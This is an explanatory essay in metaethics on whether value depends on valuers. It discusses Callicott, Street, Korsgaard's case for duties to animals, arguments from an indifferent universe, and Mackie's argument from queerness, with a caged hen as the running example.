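Callicott treats "value" as a verb first and a noun second. People can value a thing instrumentally, as they value a car, or intrinsically, as they value their children. They could value anything intrinsically, even a worn-out shoe, but he thinks they tend to do so when they see a thing as part of a community they belong to, and that argument and experience can change which things they see this way.

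His example is Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist who fought to save the thumb-sized Devil's Hole pupfish. According to *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, Pister's colleagues kept asking what good the fish was. For years he looked for uses. Its tolerance of very salty water, for example, might teach doctors about kidney disease. Eventually he answered, "What good are you?" His questioners believed they would still matter if they were no use to anyone, and he was inviting them to think of the fish the same way.

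Greaves and Read (2015), in *Where Value Resides*, accept the distinction between source and location but find difficulties with the spatial metaphor. For example, it suggests that value is something inside the fish, although nothing in the fish changes when people begin or stop valuing it. On Callicott's view, the fish has only the features for which people value it, and everything else that explains its value is a fact about those people. He accepts that the fish would have no value without valuers, writing "No valuing subject, no valuable objects."

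### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, defends a view she calls Humean constructivism. On this view, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own judgements about reasons, given the other facts. In the schema, A is each individual agent and C is coherence. Suppose the farmer thinks it wrong to leave any animal in pain for no good reason, but has never believed that hens feel much. If hens do feel pain, then on Street's view he has a reason to help the hen, whether or not he realises it.

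The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* contrasts views that base moral reasons on people's interests or desires with Kantian constructivism, which bases them on practical reason. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that reasoning about what to do commits anyone to some moral requirements. Street thinks that reasoning alone commits people to very little, and that their other commitments depend on the values they happen to start with. She also argues that the evolutionary origins of those values count against realism.

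This allows for what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. The best known is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. He has no false beliefs, reasons perfectly and holds no value that conflicts with his cruelty. On Street's view, he has every reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so. Other people still have their own reasons to stop him and can condemn him as vicious, but they can't say he has overlooked a reason.

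Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, imagined another eccentric, a man who cares about his pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street defended the man's coherence in a 2009 paper, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replied to it. Both papers discuss an interpretation on which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets his choice. Street argues that he is then like several people at war, with the earlier ones plotting against the one who must suffer. If he remained untroubled on the day itself, it would be harder to recognise what he felt as agony.

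Street suspects that intuitions about Caligula are unreliable for a similar reason. People tend to picture a human tyrant, who would almost certainly have other values that conflict with his cruelty, whereas a perfectly coherent Caligula would be more like an alien. This is a fair caution about the example, but it doesn't change what her view implies about him. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, argues that personal consistency can't give moral claims the authority they seem to have. The objection also applies to indifference, since on Street's view someone who coherently cares nothing for a drowning child would have no reason to save it.

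### Three hard cases

Imagine a man whom nobody values. He has no friends or family, and the people who pass him in the street would not mind if he died. Kantymir observes that when people say that black lives matter, they mean that everyone has a reason to treat black people in certain ways, whatever their attitudes, and not that the speakers happen to like black people. Everyone seems to have a reason to treat the unloved man in certain ways too, even though nobody values him.

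Most subjectivists can avoid saying that he is worthless. He presumably values his own life, which is enough if A can be the creature itself. If he is too depressed to value it, he might value it if he were well, or other people might value him if they vividly imagined being him. But these answers make his value depend on a psychological prediction. Callicott writes that if old age made him useless, he would still value himself and would expect others to do the same, or at least to act as if they did. The expectation is reasonable, but Callicott's theory doesn't explain what would entitle him to it if others felt differently.

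If a society gradually stopped caring about animal pain, and its actual attitudes determined what is bad, the pain of its hens would at some point stop being bad, although the hens would feel exactly what they felt before. Lewis's version can avoid this result if the people have merely stopped thinking about hens, since they might still care if they imagined the hens' lives, but not if no amount of imagining would move them.

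People living today can still condemn that society. As Schwenkenbecher and Rubin point out, a constructivist's norms against striking children may make no exception for other cultures, in which case she can truly say, by her own standard, that striking a child is wrong anywhere. The same could hold for norms about hens. The problem is that the members of the indifferent society, if they are coherent, can say just as truly, by their own standard, that people today are worrying about something that doesn't matter.

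Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, considers a prehistoric mammal that dies in agony millions of years before there are people. If human attitudes are the source of all value, its agony was bad because of attitudes that humans formed millions of years later. Kahane thinks this is odd, and that it is a problem for the theories that imply it.

A subjectivist can reply that the view doesn't require present attitudes to affect the past. A flint axe made long before museums existed can be a treasure because collectors now want it, without any change in the axe itself. But the comparison helps only a little, because it's easy to believe that the axe was no treasure until somebody wanted it, and hard to believe that the agony was neutral until somebody deplored it. It also seems that the agony would have been bad even if humans had never evolved.

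### The rigidifying reply

Some subjectivists answer that last point by fixing the standard to the attitudes people actually have, which philosophers call rigidifying. Suppose "tall" means taller than the actual average adult. If everyone had grown to seven feet, everyone would have been tall, because the standard would still be the average in the actual world. Similarly, a rigidifying subjectivist uses our actual attitudes to judge every possible situation, including those in which we have different attitudes or don't exist.

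This gives the verdicts most people want. The mammal's agony would have been bad in a world without humans, because we, as we actually are, oppose agony wherever it occurs. Torture would still be bad if everyone came to enjoy it. A subjectivist can therefore deny that changing people's attitudes would change what is valuable.

But other possible valuers could use the same device. If we had all been disposed to delight in agony, we could have fixed the standard to that delight and said, truly by that standard, that agony would be good even if nobody liked it. The theory gives no reason to favour our standard over theirs except that it is ours. Lewis admitted that his own theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, though he denied that it quite implies this. He wrote that we might have been disposed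 to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and he thought that rigidifying made this worry harder to express but did not remove it.

Rigidifying may also weaken one of subjectivism's attractions, its explanation of why people are moved by what they value. People with different attitudes would have no motive to pursue what our attitudes had fixed as good for them. López de Sa (2006) argues that realism about value, including dispositional realism, can't account for the connection between values and motivation.

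A defender can say that everyone, realists included, has to judge other possible worlds by the values they actually have. That is correct, but a realist thinks that those values could be mistaken and that something other than the values themselves would make them so. The rigidifying reply changes which sentences about the mammal are true, but it still explains why the agony was bad by the attitudes of people who lived millions of years later, so it mostly hides the worry. Letting A be the mammal works better, because the mammal was against its agony at the time and no human attitude, actual or hypothetical, is needed.

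### Must a valuer have value?

If the mammal's attitude made its agony bad, we can ask whether the mammal itself mattered. If the mammal did not matter, its attitude may seem too insignificant to create value. If it did matter, its value must have come from somewhere. Another valuer could have conferred it, but the same question arises about that valuer, and so on without end.

One way to stop the regress is to deny that valuers need value to confer it. A registrar, for example, can marry a couple without being married. This view is consistent, and Perry or Lewis could accept it. However, it explains how things come to have value without explaining why anyone should respect the valuers. A stamp collector's enthusiasm gives other people little reason to care about stamps, but an animal's aversion to pain should give them more reason to care about its pain.

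Another way is to let valuers confer value on themselves. Kant wrote that each person necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and called this "a subjective principle of human action". He added that every other rational being thinks of its existence this way on the same ground, so the principle is also objective. Callicott argues that "objective" here can only mean universal. Everyone values themselves, but their value still depends on their doing so. It doesn't follow that anyone must value anyone else, since a world of consistent egoists would also fit this description.

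Kant also limited the argument to rational beings. *Intrinsic Value in Nature* asks why a creature should have to understand that others value themselves before its own self-valuing counts. Neither infants nor hens can meet that requirement. Korsgaard accepts much of this criticism and tries to repair Kant's argument by arguing that people who treat their own good as worth pursuing must give other animals the same standing.

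## Value that comes from every creature with a point of view

Korsgaard agrees with subjectivists that a world without valuers would contain no value. Yet she concludes that every rational person, even a farmer who has never cared about hens, must treat the caged hen's pain as bad. She set out the argument in a 2004 lecture, *Fellow Creatures*, and developed it in a 2018 book of the same name.

### Good for whom?

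Korsgaard calls value "tethered". She explains in *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022) that this means everything good must be good for someone and everything important must be important to someone. Setting the hen's broken bone is good for the hen. It may also be good for the farmer, because injured hens lay fewer eggs. On her view, though, it isn't also good in a way that is independent of being good for anyone. Moore's beautiful, uninhabited world would therefore have no value.

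On Korsgaard's account, what is good for a creature depends on its function, not just on what it wants. She takes this account from Aristotle, who thought that things can be good or bad for anything that has a function. Rust is bad for a car because it stops the car from running well, but a car exists to serve people, so the rust is really bad for them. A plant's function is to maintain itself and reproduce, so a drought is bad for the plant itself. Animals also maintain themselves, partly by perceiving and acting. A hen feels hunger as unpleasant, sees grain as something to eat, and goes after it.

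When the hen does this, its aim is something that keeps it functioning. Korsgaard calls such aims final goods, and thinks they came into the world when animals evolved. Some critics find it unscientific to say that organisms have functions. She answers that the function exists from the organism's own point of view, which arose with consciousness. Her theory, unlike Perry's, implies that water from a poisoned trough is bad for the hen, however much the hen wants to drink it.

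Korsgaard also differs from utilitarians, who think that pain is bad in itself. She thinks that a creature's good is to function well, and that pleasure and pain are ways of perceiving how it is doing. When the hen feels pain, it is perceiving that its broken bone is bad for it. Pain that signals no injury is harder to explain this way. She could call it a malfunction, but that seems a roundabout explanation of why agony is bad. Her argument for duties to animals doesn't depend much on her view of pain, because she thinks the utilitarian account would support it nearly as well.

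Korsgaard agrees with O'Neill that the fact that a thing has a good of its own does not by itself give anyone a reason to promote that good. She gives moral standing to all sentient beings and, at least officially, to nothing else. In a footnote to the 2004 lecture, she admits she is tempted to go further, since a drooping plant seems to give people a reason to water it. In his review of *Fellow Creatures*, Bernstein explains that if plants or machines turned out to experience things as good or bad for them, they would count as animals in Korsgaard's sense.

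### What tethering rules out

Many people think human beings are more important than other animals, and Korsgaard asks to whom. For both a farmer and a hen, their own life matters more than the other's. To rank the two lives, we would need a point of view that belonged to nobody. On one reading of the claim that humans are more important, which Bernstein describes, human welfare is important to every creature to whom anything can be important. But this would make human welfare part of what is good for a mountain goat, which is hard to believe.

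Someone could reply that the farmer's life matters more to him than the hen's life matters to the hen, because he has plans for decades ahead. Korsgaard considers the same reply about a rabbit in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books. She says that even if it is true, the rabbit's life contains everything that can ever be good or bad for the rabbit, except perhaps the lives of its offspring. She concludes that there is "something imponderable" about such comparisons.

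John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard asks for whom it would be better. Pigs love rooting around in straw and cannot appreciate poetry, and she argues that a pig's life no more lacks poetry than a human life lacks straw. She also argues that the capacity for morality does not make humans superior. Only humans can act on principles, so only they can be morally good or evil, and it makes no sense to rank pigs lower by a standard that does not apply to them.

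Realism allows for human superiority but does not require it. A realist might say that animals are blind to part of reality, because moral reasons exist and only humans can see them. Korsgaard notes that at least two prominent realists, Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, would disagree. Nagel thinks that if cockroaches cannot consider what they should do, then there is nothing they should do, so they are not overlooking anything. But a realist who believes in untethered value, as Moore did, can say that human lives contain more of it.

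Korsgaard also denies that we can add up the goods of different creatures. Suppose that abolishing cages would relieve a thousand hens and ruin one farmer. A utilitarian adds up the hens' relief and subtracts the farmer's loss. On Korsgaard's view, each hen's relief is good for that hen, but the total is not good for anyone. She counts a change as clearly better only if it is good for some creatures and bad for none, which economists call a Pareto improvement. She thinks that a creature's pain matters because the creature matters, and in *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard* she complains that utilitarians treat people and animals as "just the place where the valuable things happen".

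This conclusion seems too strong. If a rescuer can open either a shed of a thousand hens or a cage of one, most people would think she should open the shed, and tethering alone does not explain why. Tethering also probably does not rule out totals. Each hen's relief could be good for that hen, and the rescuer could still have more reason to act when more hens will benefit. She needs only to count the creatures she can help, without supposing that the total is good for some further being.

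On this view, species have no value in themselves, because a species has no point of view and nothing can be good for it. Korsgaard thinks extinctions matter when they damage the communities that individual animals depend on. Unlike Rolston, she would say that the last two Devil's Hole pupfish have the same standing as two fish of a common species. People can still value a species for its own sake, as they value a painting, but that value is conferred, and people who don't care about the species have no obligation to it. The same is true of the last man's forest once the animals are dead, unless plants count too, as Korsgaard is tempted to think.

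### From one's own good to everyone's

If the hen's relief is good only for the hen, it is not obvious why the farmer should care about it. Korsgaard's answer starts from the farmer's own choices. It adapts Kant's argument for treating people as ends in themselves, meaning beings whose good counts for its own sake and whom nobody may use merely as tools.

Korsgaard begins with a difference between how humans and other animals act. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase and chases it, but a person can notice that she is inclined to do something and ask whether she should. Korsgaard thinks that because people are aware of their motives, they cannot act on one without endorsing it as a good enough reason.

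Suppose that a woman with a toothache decides to see a dentist. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In choosing to go, she treats the relief of her toothache as worth pursuing.
2. The relief has no free-floating value. It is good because it is good for her.
3. She therefore treats its being good for her as enough to make it worth pursuing, which is a way of treating herself as someone who matters.
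4. She expects other people to recognise this too. They should not stop her without an important reason, and they should help if she needs it. She thus takes her relief to be good absolutely, or from everyone's point of view.
5. The toothache is bad for her because she can feel, and not only because she can reason. So what she values in herself includes being a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
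6. The hen is also such a creature. To be consistent, she must treat the hen's good as good absolutely too.

Philosophers call the first part of this the regress argument, because it works back from an end to whatever makes that end good, until it reaches something that needs no further condition. In a version published in 1986, Korsgaard said the regress stopped at "humanity", Kant's word for the capacity to choose ends rationally. She recalls in *Valuing Our Humanity* that she then thought the argument showed that humanity had something like intrinsic value. She later decided that valuing comes before value. Korsgaard now holds that the woman confers value on herself by taking her own good seriously, which she must do to act for reasons at all. A realist would say instead that the woman discovers that she has value.

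This makes Korsgaard a constructivist, like Street. But Street thinks that a coherent Caligula makes no mistake, while Korsgaard thinks that anyone who makes choices, including Caligula, is already committed to the value of other creatures.

### Who makes the moral law and whom it protects

Kant, by contrast, classed animals as "things" that have value only as means, because they lack reason. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, he imagined the first man telling a sheep that nature had given it its pelt for his use and not for its own. Kant still condemned people who shot their dogs when the dogs were no longer useful, and he told his students how the philosopher Leibniz had carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it. But he thought that people owe such kindness to themselves rather than to the animals, because cruelty to animals dulls feelings that help people treat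 each other well.

Korsgaard finds this explanation incoherent. She argues that if animals are enough like people to be victims of cruelty, then cruelty to them is wrong for the same reason that cruelty to people is.

Kant denied that people owe duties to animals because he thought of morality as a law that rational beings make together. Animals cannot help make the law, so he concluded that they cannot put anyone under an obligation. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect those who did not make it. Kant's own political philosophy included "passive citizens", such as women and servants, who could not vote but whose rights the state protected. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman can still appeal to that law against a man who tries to silence her.

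Korsgaard therefore distinguishes two ways of belonging to the moral community. Active members make the moral law and must obey it. Passive members are those to whom others owe duties. A rational adult is both, while a hen is only a passive member. Korsgaard thinks an infant is more than a passive member because it is a rational being at an early stage of life, so she does not rely on Regan's comparison between animals and infants.

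The distinction shows that moral laws could protect animals, but not that they must. Kant tested moral laws by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. On Korsgaard's reading, a principle fails if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone acted on it. Nobody could borrow money by making false promises if everyone did it, because lenders would stop believing them. But killing hens for food would still provide food if everyone did it. The test does not forbid killing people either, so Korsgaard thinks the fault lies in the test. Her case for animals has to rest on the argument from rational choice instead.

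In a 2019 review of Korsgaard's book for The New York Review of Books, Nagel found her extension of Kant's argument from rational beings to animals in general "completely convincing". He also described two grounds for resisting her conclusion. One is to reject the idea of absolute value that the argument needs even for human beings.

### How much a choice commits anyone to

The first step of the argument is open to doubt. A smoker can light a cigarette while thinking there is nothing good about doing so. Korsgaard can answer that her argument concerns only rational choice, and that the smoker is not choosing rationally. But even rational people may have more modest thoughts about their ends than she supposes. The woman with the toothache could think that relief is good for her, and that this gives her a reason to see the dentist, without thinking that it gives anyone else a reason to act.

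In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard considers an egoist who says that her own interests matter only because they are hers. Korsgaard replies that this would rule out duties to people as well as to animals, and that nobody else has any reason to accept the claim. She also asks what makes the woman who will have a toothache tomorrow the same person as the woman today. If the answer is some general feature, such as having the same body, then the woman cares about whoever has that feature, and not just about "me". These replies show that egoism has unwelcome consequences, but a consistent egoist will accept them, since she is not asking for anyone's agreement.

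The example of the registrar illustrated an older objection, that a condition of all value need not be valuable itself. Korsgaard now says she doesn't need a general principle about conditions. People ordinarily show that they value someone by treating what matters to that person as important. A friend who values the woman will care whether her tooth hurts. So if the woman treats her own relief as important just because it is hers, she already values herself. This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that she must value anyone else, since a person can value one friend without valuing every stranger who resembles that friend.

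Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks the argument goes wrong at the fourth step. In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), he points out that "good from everyone's point of view" can mean either that everyone can see that a person in the woman's situation has good reason to go to the dentist, or that everyone has some reason to want her to get there. Rational choice might involve expecting others to agree that something is good in the first sense, but Korsgaard's argument requires the second.

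He illustrates the gap with two people who each plan to steal the other's poorly guarded possessions. Each can see that the other's plan makes sense, but neither has any reason to help. Similarly, with beliefs, a person may agree that a detective's evidence justifies thinking a suspect guilty, but not think so herself, because she has seen different evidence. Godfrey-Smith accepts that Korsgaard has other arguments. In her earlier book *The Sources of Normativity*, she drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that reasons are public by nature. But he doubts that ordinary choices involve anything so ambitious.

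This seems to be the most serious objection to the argument, and it applies to people as well as animals. If it succeeds, the woman's choice does not commit her to caring about other people's toothaches either. Someone who accepts Kant's argument for human beings therefore cannot use the objection to exclude the hen. Godfrey-Smith agrees with Korsgaard that people should treat farm animals very differently, though for other reasons.

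Korsgaard's definition of absolute goodness raises a related difficulty. In a passage Godfrey-Smith quotes, she says that something is absolutely good if it is good for everyone for whom things can be good. Read literally, this means that for the hen's relief to be absolutely good, it would have to be good for mountain goats and for the farmer who pays the vet. That is no more plausible than the idea that human welfare is good for goats, and the implausibility of that idea was the reason for denying that humans are absolutely important.

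She also says that an absolute good is one that can be part of a common good, which everyone can pursue together. This may include things that are good for one creature and not bad for any other. The mountain goat is then no problem, since the hen's relief does it no harm, but the farmer still is, because the vet's bill is bad for him. Korsgaard probably needs to say that the farmer must give weight to the hen's good even though it is not good for him. This does amount to more than tethered value, but it is a moral claim about what the farmer has reason to do, and it doesn't follow from the fact that all goods are good for someone. It depends on the same disputed step from the woman's own good to everyone's reasons.

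### Valuing oneself as an animal

Even if the first four steps succeed, a follower of Kant could still say that the woman values her animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. On this view, her toothache matters because it happens to someone who can reason, and the argument does not apply to the hen's pain.

An audience member raised this objection at the 2004 lecture. Korsgaard replied that anyone who said this would be lying or deceiving himself. She compared him to a white man who claims to value his freedom only as the freedom of a white man. That man would have to agree that his freedom would not matter if a genetic test showed he was really a black woman, and nobody would believe him. Gibbard suggested a further test, in the style of the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. Someone is about to lose his reason forever and can decide now whether he will be tortured afterwards,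 and the test is whether he could honestly say that the torture won't matter.

Most people could not, which is good evidence that they don't think their pain matters only while they can reason. It is weaker evidence that they value every creature that can feel, since they may care about the torture only because it will happen to them. People often care what becomes of their homes after they die without being committed to caring about all homes. Still, if the person in Gibbard's example tries to say why the torture would be so bad, the natural answer is that it would hurt, which is equally true of the hen.

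Korsgaard gives another reply in the 2018 book. Only rational beings have to think of themselves as ends in themselves, but it does not follow that they think this only about rational beings. In a passage that Nagel quotes, she writes that this restriction "seems arbitrary", because food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain are good for people as animals. But her argument is supposed to show what every rational agent must value, so she needs to show that rejecting her conclusion is inconsistent. A Kantian could say that food and freedom from pain matter because nobody can reason well when starving or in agony. That is a strange account of what is wrong with agony, but it is not obviously inconsistent.

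The Kantian can also appeal to the original regress. If it ends with the capacity for rational choice, that capacity seems to give everything else its value, including the satisfaction of animal needs. Korsgaard has changed the argument partly to avoid this conclusion. In a 2011 paper that Godfrey-Smith quotes, she says that people confer value on the animal self, the self for whom things can be naturally good or bad. On this version, reason enables people to confer value but is not what they confer it on.

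On Korsgaard's view, the agony of Kahane's prehistoric mammal was bad for it at the time, whatever humans later came to think. But she also gives reason a large role, writing that animal nature is an end in itself "because our own legislation makes it so". When the mammal died, nobody had made such a law. She can say that the law rational beings make covers every animal, including past ones, and that no rational beings could consistently make a different one. A realist will answer that the mammal's agony already gave anyone who might have come along a reason to stop it, and that rational beings only acknowledged this reason when they made the law.

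## The argument from an indifferent universe

Many people reject the realist's view of the mammal's agony because they think science has shown that the universe is indifferent to suffering. They conclude that nothing that happens to any creature matters in itself.

Hume wrote in *Of Suicide* that a man's life is "of no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster". The essay came out in London in 1777, the year after his death. Hume was answering people who thought that suicide usurps God's right to decide when a life ends, and The Open University explains that he adopted a religious stance for the sake of argument. He replied that people alter the course of nature whenever they act. If that made it a crime to shorten a life, it would be equally criminal to lengthen one by pushing away a falling stone.

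Hume did not conclude that human life is worthless. He wrote of the good he had enjoyed, and thought that pain could make a life worse than no life at all. He compared dying to stepping out of a room, and wrote that dying was the more important change to him, "but not more so to the universe".

The most famous expression of this idea is Bertrand Russell's *A Free Man's Worship* (1903). Russell described human beings as the product of "accidental collocations of atoms". He wrote that matter, blind to good and evil, "rolls on its relentless way", and that people can safely build their lives only on "unyielding despair". Yet he did not doubt that some things are good and others evil. He complained that the world of fact is not good, and urged his readers to worship goodness instead of power. In 1929 he remarked that the essay depended on a metaphysic "more platonic" than the one he held by then.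 He seems to have been a realist about value when he wrote it, and probably thought of goodness as something real that the physical world fails to match.

Calling the universe indifferent can mean that no cosmic mind cares about us, that we are tiny and short-lived, that what happens doesn't depend on what is good, or that scientists studying the world find no value in it. Each claim leads to a different argument, but only the last claim seriously threatens the idea that some things have value regardless of anyone's attitudes.

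### No cosmic mind cares about us

Taken literally, indifference is a lack of concern. The argument would then be:

1. A life has value only if some cosmic mind, such as a god, cares about it.
2. There is no such mind.
3. So no life has value.

Religious believers will deny the second premise, but the first is doubtful too. It is a version of the subjectivist schema with a cosmic mind as the valuer, so it assumes that value depends on attitudes and can't be used to show that it does. Most subjectivists would also reject it, because they think humans, or animals such as hens, can be the valuers. Kahane asks in *Is the Universe Indifferent?* why, if caring can generate value, our caring about ourselves or each other isn't enough.

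Trisel (2019), in *Why the Indifference of the Universe Is Irrelevant to Life's Meaning*, adapts a dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If the universe had preferences about what people do, either an act would be right because the universe preferred it, or the universe would prefer it because it was right. In the first case, torturing a child would be right if the universe preferred it. In the second, the act would be right for some other reason, and the universe's preference would be unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the value of a life. If a cosmic mind cared about the caged hen because the hen matters, the hen would matter without that mind. If the hen mattered only because the mind cared, a speck of dust could have mattered just as much if the mind had cared about it.

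Trisel compares people who are angry with the universe to a woman who is angry with her comatose friend for ignoring her. The universe doesn't care about anyone because it can't care about anything. Kahane adds that the universe also isn't sleepy or left-handed, which troubles nobody. He accepts that a lack of concern for suffering is more disturbing than those absences, but doubts that concern alone is what people want. If kindly extraterrestrials watched us and grieved over every misfortune, the misfortunes would still happen.

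### We are tiny and brief

Russell's dying solar system suggests a different argument:

1. Living things on Earth occupy almost none of the universe's space and time.
2. Anything so small and brief in comparison with the universe has no value.
3. So living things on Earth have no value.

The first premise is well supported, since astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains around 300 sextillion stars. There is very little reason to accept the second. Kahane argues that if the scientific picture of the world rules out objective value, it would do so even in a universe the size of a matchbox. And if objective value exists, it could exist in an infinite universe too. The size of the universe therefore has no bearing on whether value is objective.

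Size seems to have no bearing on how much value anything has. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is equally bad whether the sufferer is a giant or a Lilliputian, at the centre of the universe or at its edge. Someone could object that a thing's final value may depend on its relations to other things, as with Korsgaard's frying pan, and so might depend on its size relative to the universe. Kahane accepts that this is logically possible but sees no reason to believe it. Russell himself later wrote that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, but that we do not value him less for it.

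Life's brevity doesn't threaten its value either. If an hour without pain is good for the hen, the later death of the sun won't make that hour any less good.

Kahane thinks that people who feel crushed when they look at the night sky are really worried about significance, which he distinguishes from value. A thing is significant if it has, or brings about, enough value to deserve attention, given everything else that deserves attention. After a week of tending wounded soldiers in the American Civil War, the poet Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that "nothing we call trouble seems worth talking about". Ordinary troubles were as bad as before, but they had become insignificant compared with the soldiers' injuries.

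Empty space can't make anything insignificant in this way. One sufferer among thousands may get little attention, but a single sufferer in a vast empty hall has no competition. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, turns this point into an argument, in which "value" means final value:

1. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total value there, compared with other things in the domain.
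2. So how important something is on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the total value of the universe.
3. If only one thing in the universe has value, it makes the greatest possible difference to that total.
4. Life on Earth has value.
5. So if nothing beyond the Earth has value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

Kahane uses "life on Earth" to mean sentient life and what depends on it. The philosopher David Benatar objects that nothing can have cosmic importance without a large causal effect on the cosmos. But an exploding star has enormous effects, and it seems not to matter if it makes no difference to anything of value. The first premise is more doubtful. Korsgaard would reject it because she denies that the goods of different creatures add up to a total.

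The argument also assumes that lifeless things have no value, or very little. If unseen beauty had value, as Moore once thought, trillions of canyons on distant planets might together have more value than everything on Earth. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to feel insignificant because there are so many canyons.

Nobody yet knows whether life exists beyond Earth. If the universe contains countless civilisations, humanity may be insignificant on the cosmic scale, but the hen's pain would be just as bad as if life existed only on Earth.

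### Events take no account of what is good

Russell's phrase "blind to good and evil" suggests an argument about how events unfold:

1. If value were stance-independent, events would tend to favour what is good.
2. Disease, earthquakes and hunger strike without regard to what is good.
3. So value is not stance-independent.

Kahane thinks that people who call the universe indifferent mainly mean this mismatch between events and value. But realists have no reason to accept the first premise. They believe that there are truths about what is good, but they need not believe that these truths make good things happen. A doctor can be right that an infection is bad for her patient, even though its being bad does nothing to stop it.

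The complaint also presupposes that some things are good and others bad. As Kahane notes, Russell's matter could not be blind to good and evil if nothing were good or evil. So people can't consistently use the universe's blindness to evil as proof that nothing is evil. Atheists face a similar difficulty if they say both that suffering is insignificant on the cosmic scale and that a good God would never have allowed it. The complaint doesn't prove realism, though, because a subjectivist can also make it by the standard of human attitudes.

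Kahane doubts that the mismatch is complete. Evolution has no aim, yet it has produced creatures that can enjoy themselves, think and love. It has also produced predation, disease and starvation. So people who call the universe indifferent are probably complaining that horrific, undeserved suffering happens so often, not that events never favour the good.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

The remaining argument starts from what scientists need in order to explain the world:

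1. We should believe only in what the best scientific account of the world requires.
2. That account does not require stance-independent values.
3. So we should not believe in stance-independent values.

This is a direct challenge to realism. It leaves subjectivism alone, since any full account of the world will include creatures with attitudes.

Mackie called his version the argument from queerness, meaning strangeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into two strands. The first is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and the second is that people would need an equally unusual ability to detect them. *The Argument from Queerness* cautions that the objection is not to strangeness alone, since quarks and black holes are strange too. Physicists need quarks to explain what they observe,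 whereas nobody seems to need objective values to explain anything.

Mackie found "objective prescriptivity" strange. This is the idea that a fact could give people a reason to act regardless of what they want. If a hen weighs two kilograms, that gives a farmer a reason to act only if he has some relevant aim, such as selling it by weight. But if the hen's pain is objectively bad, he has a reason to relieve it even if he doesn't care about hens.

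A realist might try to remove the strangeness by saying that the pain's badness is simply the way it feels, since feelings are familiar. But she would still have to explain why the hen's feeling gives a reason to a farmer who doesn't care about it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare raises a related question. If an act is wrong because it causes great pain, what kind of "because" is this? The wrongness doesn't follow from the pain by logic or from the meanings of the words, yet the two can't go together by coincidence.

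Most philosophers read Mackie as arguing that nothing is good or bad at all. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out this standard reading in terms of moral obligation. Applied to badness, it runs:

1. Part of what "bad" means is that a bad thing is objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So nothing is bad.

Berker thinks that Mackie accepted only the second premise. He counts forty-six places where Mackie says there are no objective values and none where Mackie says there are no moral values. On this reading, Mackie thought that people wrongly believe values are objective, but that values do exist as products of human concerns. That would explain why he called his book *Inventing Right and Wrong* and went on to defend a moral theory in it. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, argues instead that Mackie stayed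 neutral on whether people can make moral judgements without presupposing objective value. Whatever Mackie believed, the second premise is the one that threatens realism, and only someone who also accepts the first has to conclude that the hen's pain isn't bad.

### Whether reasons for belief are just as strange

Suppose a vet looks at an X-ray that clearly shows a break in the hen's bone. She has a reason to believe that the bone is broken, even if she would rather go home and not believe it. Her reason seems to hold whatever she wants, which is what Mackie found so strange about values. Realists use cases like this to reply:

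1. If objective reasons for action are too strange to exist, so are objective reasons for belief.
2. There are objective reasons for belief.
3. So objective reasons for action are not too strange to exist.

Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends values by comparing them with something equally open to suspicion. The comparison with reasons for belief is awkward for Mackie's followers, because if there are no such reasons, it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to believe the argument from queerness.

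Some error theorists deny the first premise. They say that reasons for belief are relative to a standard or aim, such as having true beliefs. On their view, the X-ray makes it very likely that the bone is broken, and anyone who wants the truth will take notice, so no strange authority is needed. Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, answers that moral reasons could also be treated as relative to some end, a proposal that error theorists such as Joyce and Jonas Olson have criticised. Given what they say about moral reasons, Das argues, there is a strong case that either both kinds of reason exist or neither does.

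Others accept the comparison and give up objective reasons of both kinds. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) defends a response along these lines and concludes that the objections to it will do little to move people who already reject reasons that bind everyone regardless of their aims. This position isn't self-refuting, since an argument can have true premises and a true conclusion even if nobody has an objective reason to accept it. But if the vet ignored the X-ray, someone who held this view could call her belief false or careless but couldn't say that she had a reason, whatever her aims, to believe otherwise.

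Mackie's followers can also rely less on the strangeness of objective values and more on an explanation of why people believe in them. According to *Patterns of objectification*, Mackie traced this belief to a "tendency to read our feelings into their objects". If the hen's pain disturbs people and they project that feeling onto the pain, this explains why they call it bad without supposing that it is objectively bad. Some philosophers add an evolutionary explanation. A realist who identifies the badness of pain with how it feels can reply that how pain feels helps explain why people think it is bad. The two sides then disagree about whether how pain feels gives everyone a reason, and the projection explanation alone doesn't settle that disagreement.

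The companions-in-guilt reply makes it harder to reject objective value merely for being unlike the things physicists study, though it does not prove that anything has objective value. This matters because almost all error theorists rely largely on some form of the queerness argument, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* observes.

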